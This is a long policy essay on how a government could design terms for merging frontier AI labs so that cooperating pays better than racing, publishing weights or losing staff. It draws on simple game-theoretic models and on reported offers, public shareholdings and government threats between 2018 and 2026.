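# Designing a merger of AI labs so that cooperating pays better than defecting

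## Why a lab might defect before a merger, and what terms can change that

In debates about governing advanced AI, consolidation means merging several private AI labs, by agreement or by law, into one publicly supervised organisation (the merged entity). The sponsor is the government or group of governments that organises the merger and sets its terms. Supporters expect a single developer to be more careful than rivals who fear losing a race, and to have fewer copies of dangerous models to guard.

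In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, counts three or four private organisations that can build the most advanced models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Plans for merging them differ mostly in how much force they involve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies build a public-private partnership, give it priority access to the best chips, and absorb the private developers once it is running well. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a more coercive plan, a single project under the direct control of the US government, and takes no position on its merit. The News International reports in *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating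 all rivals* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a merger of the main labs as one of three possible endgames for the industry.

No government has carried out such a plan. At the start of December 2026, the heads of several labs were asking for binding limits on themselves, but Congress had not passed a new law, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

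People who study consolidation disagree about whether anyone should attempt it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) expects a single project to reduce racing among Western labs, though perhaps not by much, and to concentrate power, since no competitor would remain to expose malpractice or sell the public comparable systems. It cannot tell whether a merger would slow or speed the race with China. It calls the overall balance "very unclear" and guesses that a merger is "probably net bad". It also denies that a merger is inevitable, because rising training costs push towards fewer labs but not necessarily one, and a government can involve itself through contracts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of MIRI, an AI safety organisation, calls an American national project that races to superintelligence "reckless and dangerous"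 and argues for a global halt. It nonetheless lists among its most important open questions how such a project could bring in the other AI projects. The question matters whether or not one favours merging, because a merger that the labs have already defeated by the time it takes effect has all the drawbacks and few of the benefits.

### Three ways to defect

Defection is any act before or during consolidation that defeats its purpose. A lab can speed up its training, let key people and assets move beyond the merger's reach, or publish its model weights, the trained numbers that let anyone with a copy run and modify the model. A merger has to pass through debate, negotiation and probably legislation, so labs would learn of it months or years before it bound them, and they could start preparing before they were sure it would happen.

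Training faster is the most obvious response. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stake of every lab, so each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It keeps the whole benefit of arriving early, including better odds of winning the commercial prize. Gan expresses the result as a hurdle: the cut in cumulative hazard that a lab demands before it will accept one more month of delay. With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a number κ for how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds, the hurdle is

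Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan's values of N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5 give about 8.3% a month, whereas labs under a common rule would accept the delay at 0.25%. The racing labs get through the critical period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule. The scenario is illustrative, and Gan chose κ to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed, so these numbers show the direction of the incentive better than its size.

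Gan does not model a merger, but the formula suggests how announcing one could change the labs' behavior. Suppose the sponsor divides the merged entity according to how advanced each lab is on the valuation date, the day or period that decides what each owner is paid. A lead of a few weeks would then become a permanently larger stake, which amounts to a higher κ. When Gan doubles κ, research's share of each lab's computing power rises from 50% to 95%, the most the model allows. When Gan sets κ to zero, so that speed earns no prize, the share falls to 0.33%. A valuation date already in the past would push in that direction, at least for the part of a lab's reward that comes through the merger. The date matters more because, by jhallard's account, the leading labs overtake one another within weeks or even days. A sponsor who pays by rank on a date known in advance gives each lab a reason to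 time its biggest training run for that date.

A lab might publish its weights before a merger even though it would lose some sales. A lab that trails the others may expect a small share of the merged entity and little say in running it. If it releases its best model, it gives up a modest business and removes much of the reason to merge, because outsiders can then build on that model without supervision. They can also remove the safeguards, often with little computing power, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A leading lab might threaten to publish its weights to get better terms. Some people would publish the weights because they believe advanced AI should be widely available.

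Gan finds that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This result doesn't extend to one lab releasing one model just before a merger, which gives rivals something to copy and no reason to slow down. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out.

People are a lab's most mobile asset. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers can change labs at will, and jhallard thinks the knowledge of a handful of them separates a leading lab from an average one. Meta hired top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but jhallard judges that it still did not regain its place among the leaders. A few departures can damage the lab that loses them without creating much of a rival elsewhere. This is a problem for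 a merged lab that needs its teams intact, but less of one for a sponsor who mainly fears new competitors.

### Four terms

A sponsor can offer or impose four main terms. Conditional payment is compensation that a lab or person loses by breaking the terms, and it is mainly meant to deter the publication of weights. Shares in the merged entity discourage both racing and sabotage, because owners lose when the entity loses value. A standstill obliges labs to freeze large training runs and weight publication until the merger is complete, so that they don't rush beforehand. Grandfathering lets people or firms already in place keep their position, pay or rights, temporarily or permanently. It is meant to prevent departures and to stop leaders who would otherwise lose their posts from resisting.

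The standstill works only if it binds every lab. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone gets only part of the risk reduction that a common rule achieves, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A voluntary pledge by every lab does not hold, because once all have slowed, each gains by speeding up again. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has drawn the same conclusion about limits on AI development generally: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

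### The two conditions

Any package built from these terms must meet two conditions. The participation condition requires the whole offer to be worth at least as much to the lab or researcher as their outside option, which is what they would get by refusing. The incentive condition requires that, after joining, they do at least as well by keeping the terms as by breaking them.

The incentive condition follows from a short comparison. Suppose the offer consists of an amount A that the lab keeps whatever it does and a conditional payment B. Breaking the terms brings a gain G, and the sponsor detects the breach with probability q. A lab that keeps the terms receives A + B. A lab that breaks them receives A + G, and also B if it escapes detection, which happens with probability 1 − q. Keeping the terms therefore pays when

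A + B ≥ A + G + (1 − q)B, which simplifies to qB ≥ G.

The amount A cancels out because the lab receives it whether it cooperates or defects. Generous terms that don't depend on a lab's conduct can persuade it to join, but they don't give it a reason to stay honest afterwards.

In an example with invented numbers, the conditional payment B is 40 units of money. If a lab publishes its weights, everyone sees it at once, so q = 1 and the payment deters publication if the lab would gain less than 40 from it. A hidden training run is harder to detect. If the sponsor detects such runs half the time, q = 0.5 and the same payment deters them only if the lab would gain less than 20. To deter a lab that would gain 30 from training in secret, the sponsor must raise B above 60 or q above 0.75.

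It is unclear whether 0.5 is too low or too high for hidden training. Frontier training needs many chips, which sit in a small number of data centres that a government can find and watch. But a lab uses the same chips to serve customers and to research capabilities and safety, as Gan's model assumes, so an inspector can't tell from a busy data centre what the chips are doing. Detection probably depends more on access to the lab's records and staff than on counting hardware.

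The formula also assumes that the sponsor always pays honest labs. If a lab thinks there is only an even chance that a future government will honour the promise, a promised payment of 40 is worth only 20 to it, and the largest gain the payment can deter falls by half, to 20 for publication and 10 for hidden training. A long delay before payment gives the sponsor more time to catch breaches but also gives the lab more reason to doubt the promise, so any payment schedule has to balance the two.

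Shares add a second deterrent, which works even if defection goes undetected. In the same illustration, suppose a lab holds a quarter of the merged entity, and its secret training run would lower the entity's value by 40 through an accident or a renewed race. The lab would lose 10 on its shares whether or not it was caught, so the package now deters gains of up to 30, rather than 20. The protection is partial because the lab, like Gan's labs, still ignores the damage that falls on others, which here is three quarters of the total.

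### What refusing is worth

How much the sponsor must offer a lab depends on the lab's outside option, which might be moving to a friendlier country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that this option is close to worthless for American labs. Advanced chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and physically moving them abroad counts as an export even when nobody sells them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to freeze assets and block dealings with foreign parties, which would cover money and model weights. The president can use both without asking Congress. Smugglers move chips a few thousand at a time, whereas a frontier lab would have to move millions. A lab that left its chips behind would struggle to buy new ones and would lose its American investors and banks.

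A lab that refuses to merge but stays in the country is harder for the government to stop than one that tries to leave. Redwood Research points out that a president cannot seize private property without the consent of Congress, and that the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired, so blocking an exit is much easier than nationalising a company. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that other powers in the same Act might let the executive steer the supply of computing power to a government project, which would amount to a ban on large training runs anywhere else, but acknowledges that lawyers may well contest that reading. Reserving chips for the partnership, as in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would be a gentler way to get a similar effect. Because the government can block an exit but cannot easily seize a lab, the two sides would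 probably bargain, with the government in the stronger position.

A weak outside option reduces what a sponsor must offer a lab to join, but only to a point. The total offer must at least match the outside option, and the conditional part, B, must be at least G/q, the gain from hidden training divided by the chance of detection. The smallest offer that meets both requirements is the larger of these two amounts. In the illustration, a gain of 30 and an even chance of detection require B to be at least 60. If the lab could get 100 by refusing, the sponsor must offer 100 in total, of which at least 60 is conditional. If the outside option falls to 50, the offer can fall only to 60. If the sponsor offered just 50, the lab might join and still gain from hidden training.

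Coercion can also drive away the people a merger needs. In a thought experiment by jhallard, work slows at a lab under government compulsion, three or four essential researchers leave within a month, investors mark the company down, and the state ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier. The details are invented, and jhallard, who worked in the industry, may overrate its fragility. Still, pressure on a company doesn't affect its staff in the same way. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave the country with their own money, so the sponsor must meet a separate participation condition for each person it wants to keep.

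### What money cannot do

Publishing weights is the hardest defection to handle in practice, although it looks easy in the arithmetic because detection is certain. A sponsor who discovers a hidden training run can stop it and take custody of the model. If a lab publishes its weights, the sponsor can cancel the payment but cannot recover the copies already on other people's machines. Forfeiture can only work by deterring publication beforehand, so it has to deter every lab. If four labs each had an independent 5% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one did would be about 19%.

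Even a sponsor that is certain to detect when weights leave a lab may not know who was responsible. Management may have released them, an employee may have leaked them, or a foreign service may have stolen them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that labs may be unable to stop theft by determined states without government help. If the lab forfeits B in every case, it is penalized for leaks and thefts it did not choose, and will ask for more money to join. If it forfeits B only for deliberate release, it has a motive to disguise a release as a theft. The sponsor can avoid this problem only by limiting who can copy the weights, which means putting government-grade security into the labs before the merger closes.

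Some people may publish the weights out of conviction. Their G is not a sum of money, and there may be no affordable B that exceeds it. According to jhallard, many of the core researchers at frontier labs already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about mission and interesting problems than about the next million. Anthropic was founded by senior OpenAI employees who left over safety, a choice that looked financially foolish at the time. A researcher who shares Forethought's fear of a single, unaccountable project could see publishing the weights as a public duty.

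The design of the merged entity can ease worries about concentrated power, a motive for defecting that payment cannot address. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the first stage of training and to safety testing, and requiring it to share models nearly as capable as the leading ones with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. People with those worries would then have less reason to rebel.

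Employees' convictions can also help the sponsor. According to Ya Libnan, many people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models they have in-house, and some want to stop training new ones. Nobody needs to pay these people not to publish. They would probably welcome a standstill, and they are the most likely to resign if the merged entity lifts it to race.

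## What labs have been offered and threatened with, 2018 to 2026

### Two offers between labs

In its Charter, a statement of principles that Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI offered to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. AGI is roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI asked for no payment in return. It made the offer because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. The two sides would work out the specifics case by case, and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

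OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival had good values, was careful enough, and had a better than even chance of success. No outside body could enforce the promise, and those who would lose by it got nothing in return. That mattered little in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no shareholders. By October 2026 it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Its investors would now compare that sum with an offer of zero, so the promise fails their participation condition by a very wide margin.

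The Charter offered OpenAI's help only to a rival that was careful, and few later offers tie their reward to conduct in this way. But a rival that doubted OpenAI would keep its word had no reason to slow down, and the grounds for doubt have grown. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that its new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, would publish the Charter, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to act on it. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a newer set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and Euronews (2026) found no mention there of stepping aside for anyone.

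OpenAI also made one actual approach to a competitor, proposing a merger to Anthropic in November 2023 after its board had dismissed Altman. Amodei turned it down fairly quickly. This account comes second-hand from 24 Канал's *OpenAI спробувала злитися з конкурентною фірмою Anthropic на тлі кризи*, a Ukrainian report that relies on the technology publication The Information. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had left in late 2020, reportedly because he feared that the company was putting profit ahead of safety. He had little reason to merge his new lab with OpenAI during a crisis over the same question. Anthropic was much smaller then than it is now, so the refusal suggests that a founder's outside option includes independence as well as money.

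### Mergers by government order

Two plans from 2025 rely less on the labs' consent. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has two endings. In the more hopeful one, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry for national defence, against the American companies trailing OpenBrain, the fictional leader. He effectively shuts down their AGI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, more than doubling its share of the world's supply.

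The owners of the trailing companies would be paid for their hardware but lose the business it supported. Their researchers would lose the machines they work on, and the sale would give them no reason to stay in the field or keep quiet about what they know. OpenBrain's owners and leaders would do very well. These outcomes would depend only on who was ahead when the president acted, not on how safely anyone had behaved. Labs that saw such a rule coming would race harder because, as in Gan's model, the prize for a small lead would have become very large. The plan may also depend on the Act's expired seizure powers.

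The other plan is the allied public-private partnership, led by the United States, which would get the best chips first and absorb the private developers once it ran well. Until then, a lab's owners could weigh its offer against keeping a thriving independent business. Afterwards, their company would have fallen behind for lack of chips and would be worth less. A lab that expected the partnership to succeed would therefore do better to join early, while one that expected it to fail would wait.

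Staff can move to the partnership one by one, without waiting for their employer's owners to agree. This helps the partnership but makes the labs less valuable before it buys them. Owners might respond by tying researchers down with pay that vests late, or by rushing to release products while they still have a team. The sponsor could soften this by letting a private lab keep its chip supply only as long as it publishes no weights and respects a cap on training. That would give labs a reason to cooperate in the years before they join, when no merger payment yet binds them.

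### Altman's three endgames

A merger of the leading labs came up again in October 2026, this time inside OpenAI. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 October Altman described to his staff three ways the race might end. The Information reported the meeting on 19 October, and the accounts that follow all derive from its report.

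Altman favoured an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. It would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much computing power the world uses. He called the merger option the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, by 龙 for a Chinese financial site, recounts that Hassabis had proposed an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory jointly run by many countries, about ten years earlier. It would effectively merge the main AI companies, or pool what they produce, and supply new models to the participating countries. In the remaining scenario, which Altman called terrible, one developer builds AI that improves itself, grows rich enough to cut its rivals off from chips, and wins the race.

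In a merger, owners would give up their company for cash or a share of a larger one. Under pooling, they would keep the company but hand over its most valuable product, so they would need a payment for each model rather than a single price for the firm. Leaders would keep their posts under pooling but might lose them in a merger. Altman's outline, as the press reported it, described an institution but settled none of these questions and made no concrete offer.

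Altman did explain why OpenAI was not about to join a merger. Both the merger and the international body need companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, and he told staff that OpenAI could not give way to its competitors in the meantime. The company would decide within a year which path to promote. His remark fits a lab that would accept a merger if everyone joined but won't act alone, and it fits equally well a lab that likes to be on record as open to cooperation while it races. Altman's words don't show which is true, and OpenAI's conduct won't either until someone makes a real offer that binds all the labs at once.

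On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaned away from merging in *People must remain in control of the future*. It asked for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. It also said it believed in an industry "in which many companies can succeed", rather than one with a sole winner. OpenAI complained that it makes costly safety decisions, such as its pause in September, without knowing whether other labs hold themselves to similar standards.

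OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch a more modest body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, around the turn of the year. Infobae treats it as a reduced version of the Hassabis idea, although it resembles FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, much more than CERN. 龙 reports that it would support independent evaluators inside each lab and set rules for reporting incidents, and that the founders disagree about whether it should run its own tests. Owners would keep their companies and leaders would keep their jobs. Meta and Nvidia oppose the plan because they think it would shield the three biggest labs from smaller competitors. The plan meets the participation condition for its three founders because it requires so little of them, and it would leave them free to compete as hard as before on everything it does not regulate.

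### Public shareholdings

In 2026 the offer politicians discussed most was a public shareholding in the labs. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, payable in stock. People in the industry had a stake of 1% to 5% in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), which also reported that Altman had pressed the general idea on the Trump administration for a year. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman wanted each leading AI company to contribute 5% of its equity. The shares would go to a government-run fund that would give Americans a share in AI's growth, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*.

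President Trump welcomed the idea in June without settling on a plan. In a TIME interview published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalising the labs but answered "I might" when asked about taking shares (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The administration and Anthropic had both denied discussing a stake in the company. Anthropic later pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund before its stock-market listing, according to a headline in The News International.

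Under any of these plans, owners and employee shareholders would give up shares, while leaders would keep their posts. In return, the companies would get goodwill and perhaps protection. In *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, a former Trump aide told the Washington Examiner that executives had to "play ball or he can just turn off the money".

A public shareholding does not by itself merge labs, because each lab keeps its own management, staff, chips and models. It also does not reward restraint. Suppose a lab would be worth 100 if it raced and 90 if it held back. If its owners first give 5% to the public, their remaining shares are worth 95 if the lab races and 85.5 if it holds back. If they give 50%, the figures are 50 and 45. Racing is still worth more to the owners, because they give up the same fraction whether or not the lab races.

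A government that held half the votes in every lab would be well placed to order all of them to slow down together, which would achieve much of what a merger is for. The Sanders plan would have this effect only if the shares carried votes and the government used them. The precedent suggests it would not, because the government took no board seat when it bought about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025, according to CoinGape.

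A government that holds shares but doesn't vote them may come to prefer that labs race. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion and concluded that the government would have a financial incentive to help the companies grow. Fortune (2026) objected that a stake in companies burning tens of billions of dollars a year is really a bailout. Investors who believed that would expect the public to absorb some of a lab's losses, and would finance more risk.

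In late November, Trump extended the idea to the chipmaker Nvidia. White House officials told reporters to take his interest seriously, though he had not yet raised it with the company. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, objected that Nvidia needs no government help, and that Trump worried about claims of insider trading. That worry would be stronger for a government sponsoring a merger of labs, since it would profit from chip sales while deciding how many chips each lab may use. A standstill on large training runs would then lower the value of its Nvidia shares.

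A shareholding could still be the basis of a better offer. The labs could each place 5% of their shares in a common fund, which could return them after several years to every lab that had neither published its weights nor trained in secret. A company worth $1 trillion would have $50 billion at risk. The plan that Altman floated would give the shares to the public whatever the labs do, so it gives them no incentive to cooperate.

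### Threats

In 2026 the government directed most of its threats at Anthropic. In contract talks with the Pentagon, the company asked for two exceptions to military use of its Claude models, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on military terms. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Either measure would have penalized Anthropic for refusing, but their justifications conflict, since invoking the Act implies that the models are too important to do without and the label implies that they are too dangerous to use.

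It is unclear how much this cost Anthropic. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a policy brief for Congress, note that the Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion by May. The contract was worth at most about 1.4% of the February figure. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after the announcement. Some defence contractors stopped using Anthropic's models, and the company told the courts that the government was harming it irreparably. The rapid revenue growth doesn't disprove that claim, because the company might otherwise have grown faster.

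A second, broader measure came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, away from any foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic suspended the models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*), and Harris and Cho add that it did so for all customers. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Read literally, the order would also have covered foreign researchers inside the lab, so it threatened staff as well as owners.

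In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, presented this episode as a model for dealing with labs that don't cooperate. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model whose safeguards users had broken, and that the government had put it under export controls within two hours. This is one party's account of the dispute. Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, where he handles relations with the labs, so they have to take his warning seriously.

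Such threats lower a lab's outside option, which is what it can expect if it refuses to merge. Suppose a lab would be worth 100 on its own, and the government threatens measures that would reduce its value by 60 if it refuses to join. If the lab sees an even chance that the government will follow through, refusing is worth 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 70, so the sponsor can offer 70 instead of 100. The threat lapses once the lab has joined, so at least 60 of the 70 must still depend on the lab's compliance to deter the secret training run in the earlier illustration, which had a gain of 30 and an even chance of detection.

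The government can also threaten to penalize labs that join and then break the terms. If a detected breach brings a penalty P on top of the lost payment B, a lab does at least as well by keeping the terms when q(B + P) ≥ G. Each unit of penalty then replaces a unit of conditional payment, at no cost to the sponsor. In the illustration, a penalty of 20 cuts the necessary payment from 60 to 40.

The saving disappears if the government punishes labs that keep the terms too. Let r be the chance that it does. The lab now avoids the penalty by behaving well only to the extent that q exceeds r, and the condition becomes

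qB + (q − r)P ≥ G.

If r is 0.25, the payment must rise from 40 to 50. If r equals q, the penalty has no deterrent effect and the payment must return to 60. The lab will also want more money to join, because it expects to be wrongly penalized some of the time.

The events of 2026 give labs reason to think r is well above zero. Anthropic was punished in February for insisting on limits to how the military could use its models, which is a form of restraint. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations and found that the department had violated the company's First and Fifth Amendment rights. In September an appeals court upheld the other, so the Pentagon may still remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Courts can therefore correct an arbitrary penalty, but slowly and only in part. A sponsor's threat would work better if it named the forbidden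 conduct in advance. 龙 describes a draft bill proposed by Anthropic that comes closer to this. It would let the Commerce Department stop a lab's training or deployment if its AI could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

Threats can also hasten the defection a sponsor fears most, the publication of a lab's weights. Labs keep their weights private partly because doing so earns them income. If the government convinces a lab that it will lose that income anyway, the lab has less to lose by publishing. The sponsor therefore needs custody of the weights, or at least tight control over copying, before it makes severe threats.

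Full seizure is a remote threat for now. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, warned his peers in June that people who want to nationalise the labs had momentum, according to Fortune. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control in any form, and Trump has rejected nationalisation outright. A lab deciding whether to refuse a merger would put the chance of seizure under Trump close to zero, and the chance of export controls much higher.

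That pattern partly supports what the research group Convergence Analysis called "soft nationalization" in 2024. The group expected the US government to gain control over the labs gradually, through oversight, contracts and other policy tools, instead of taking ownership in one step. Washington did use several such tools in 2026, but against one company at a time and for different purposes, and the labs still compete as hard as before. Such control could prepare for consolidation by weakening the labs' outside options, but it does not bring their teams, chips or models together. A lab under pressure from several agencies at once also may not know which demands it must meet to be left alone.

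### The case for paying nothing

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders reject the assumption behind all of these offers, that someone should compensate the labs or at least bargain with them. Their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if they fail in the financial markets. One part would operate like the national laboratories and develop new models. The other would run the computing infrastructure like a public water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated fees.

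They want no golden parachutes for executives or investors, and they would end the highest researchers' salaries. Pay should follow the civil service, and anyone dissatisfied can leave. They offer the companies and their staff a return to the founding mission of developing AI safely in the public interest. They think the market may well force a decision, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, customers are learning to economise, and free competitors are only a few months behind.

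The terms of Schneier and Sanders satisfy owners mostly because they assume the company has failed. Shareholders in a failed company have an outside option near zero, so an offer near zero meets the participation condition. That premise had not come true by the end of November 2026. Day (2026), *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*, an opinion piece hostile to the closed labs, reports that Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $81.3 billion on 18 November, the largest on record. Shareholders in a listed company can see the value of their outside option in the share price every trading day. A government that wanted to apply these terms to a healthy lab would have to take it by force, and American law would then require compensation.

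The argument is weaker for staff even if the labs do fail, because a researcher's alternative is whatever other employers will pay. Google and Meta finance their AI work from large existing businesses and could hire the best people from a bankrupt OpenAI within weeks. Schneier and Sanders partly concede this, since they would let unhappy employees leave for any private lab that can still afford to pay much more. Civil-service pay is hardest to sustain during the merger, when the sponsor most needs the teams to stay together, and becomes easier after a full consolidation, when fewer labs are left to bid for staff. Some researchers would accept it, including those who are already rich and care more about the mission, but they may not be the ones the sponsor needs.

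Paying nothing also removes the conditional payment. With B at zero, the condition qB ≥ G fails for any positive gain, however good the inspectors are, unless penalties make up the difference. The problem is particularly bad at a failing lab, whose weights no longer earn much and whose employees have little to lose by publishing them. This troubles Schneier and Sanders less than it would other advocates of a merger, because they want the most important models to become open and regard the pursuit of AGI as fanciful. A public agency that published its models would be doing roughly what they ask. Their terms would not suit a sponsor who merges labs to keep dangerous models contained.

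The argument against paying labs still carries weight when they are solvent. If a government rewards companies for not releasing dangerous models, such models become more valuable to build, and investors may finance new labs in the hope that the government will buy them out. The government can limit this by paying only for what existed before it announced the scheme and by forbidding new labs to train models above a set size. It then has to persuade the excluded developers that the size limit protects the public, even though it is paying their larger rivals for obeying it.

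## How large a share each lab needs: three formal models

A sponsor that pays the labs in shares must decide how large each share should be, and what a lab will accept depends on what it expects the others to do. Economists have studied why a firm might want its rivals to merge without it, and how a share in a competitor's success can make a race less intense.

### The last lab to sign

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds studied firms that sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to produce in *Losses from Merger* (1980), a working paper that became *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983). Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. With n equal firms, each produces 1/(n + 1) and the price is also 1/(n + 1), so each earns 1/(n + 1)².

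Five firms therefore earn 1/36 each. If four of them merge, two firms remain and each earns 1/9. The four partners together earned 4/36, or 1/9, before the merger, so they gain nothing. The fifth firm's profit quadruples because the merged firm cuts output to raise the price, and the fifth firm sells twice as much at that higher price.

If all five firms merge, they earn the monopoly profit of 1/4, or 1/20 each. A firm that stays out while the other four merge earns 1/9, so each firm would rather be the one that stays out. To win over the last firm, the others would have to offer it 4/9 of the merged business, about 44%. But any of the five can present itself as the last to sign, and five claims of 4/9 add up to about 220% of the business.

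Salant and colleagues found that a merger in this setting loses money for its members unless at least 80% of the firms join. The threshold is 80% in an industry of five and higher for every other size. They also note that firms outside such a merger always do better than those inside it.

A sponsor can weaken the holdout's position by making the merger conditional on every lab signing. With five firms, one that refuses then earns 1/36 instead of 1/9, so an equal share of 1/20 looks attractive. This works only if the labs believe the sponsor would call the merger off. Under the formula, that threat is believable with four firms, which is close to the number of frontier labs. If one refuses, the other three would earn 1/9 together by merging and 3/25 by staying apart, so they would not want to merge without it.

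Large fixed costs weaken that argument. Salant and colleagues assume none in their main example, but a merged AI lab would pay for one frontier training run instead of four or five. In the five-firm case, four firms that merge without the fifth would save three of these payments. They would now gain by going ahead, so their threat to cancel is no longer credible. The fifth firm would still rather stay out unless the fixed cost is more than 2.75 times what each firm earned before the merger, not counting that cost. Some labs may be in that position today, since they spend far more than they earn, but their investors are betting that it won't last.

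The example also fits AI labs badly in other ways. Its profits come from charging customers more. A public sponsor would probably limit those price increases, leaving less for the partners to divide and less for an outsider to gain. The outsider can double its output at will, whereas a lab would need more chips. The firms in the example sell forever at a steady pace, while labs are racing. In Gan's race model, going from three competitors to two roughly halves each lab's hurdle for accepting delay, to 4.3% a month. A merger that leaves one lab outside could therefore still slow the race, even though the outside lab would profit most from it.

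### Sharing the prize of a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which Tan revised in May 2026, models a race with one large prize and a danger that everyone shares. Two players can each deploy AGI at any time. The one that does so first is the leader and the other is the follower. A working AGI is worth V, and the chance that deployment goes safely is π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The leader pays a cost I that it cannot get back, and the follower receives a share S of the value. If deployment goes wrong, each player loses D, whoever caused it. Writing x for (1 − π)D, the expected loss from catastrophe, the payoffs are:

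Leader: (1 − S)πV − x − I

Follower: SπV − x

A player prefers to lead when (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. The expected loss x from a catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to lead.

Suppose I = 100, D = 1,000 and π = 0.8, which makes x = 200, and the winner takes everything, so S = 0. A player prefers leading to following once V passes 125. At V = 300 the leader expects 240 − 200 − 100 = −60 and the follower expects −200, so each player rushes to lead despite the expected loss. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 125 to 375. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 625.

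A larger S makes it less painful to come second. Players deploy when V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), and the planner would deploy when it reaches (I + 2x)/π. The two are equal when 1 − 2S = I/(I + 2x), which gives the smallest share that ends reckless racing:

S = x/(I + 2x)

In the example this is 200/500 = 0.4. With that share, a player at V = 300 expects −156 from leading and −104 from following, so it holds back.

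The follower needs a larger share when the technology is more dangerous. If deployment is 99% safe, the follower needs only about 8%. At 95% it needs 25%, and at 50% it needs 45%. As x grows, the leader's cost I matters less and S approaches one half, where neither player gains by being first. Nobody can measure x precisely, so Tan recommends erring toward a larger share, arguing that a delay only postpones the benefits of AGI while a catastrophe is permanent.

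Tan leaves races with more than two players to later work, but the same steps apply. If each of N − 1 followers receives S and the leader keeps the rest, the required share becomes x/(I + Nx). With four labs and the same numbers, each follower needs about 22%, which leaves 33% for the leader. A sponsor could therefore give the most advanced lab at most about one and a half times the share of each other lab, which limits how much it can vary shares by rank on the valuation date.

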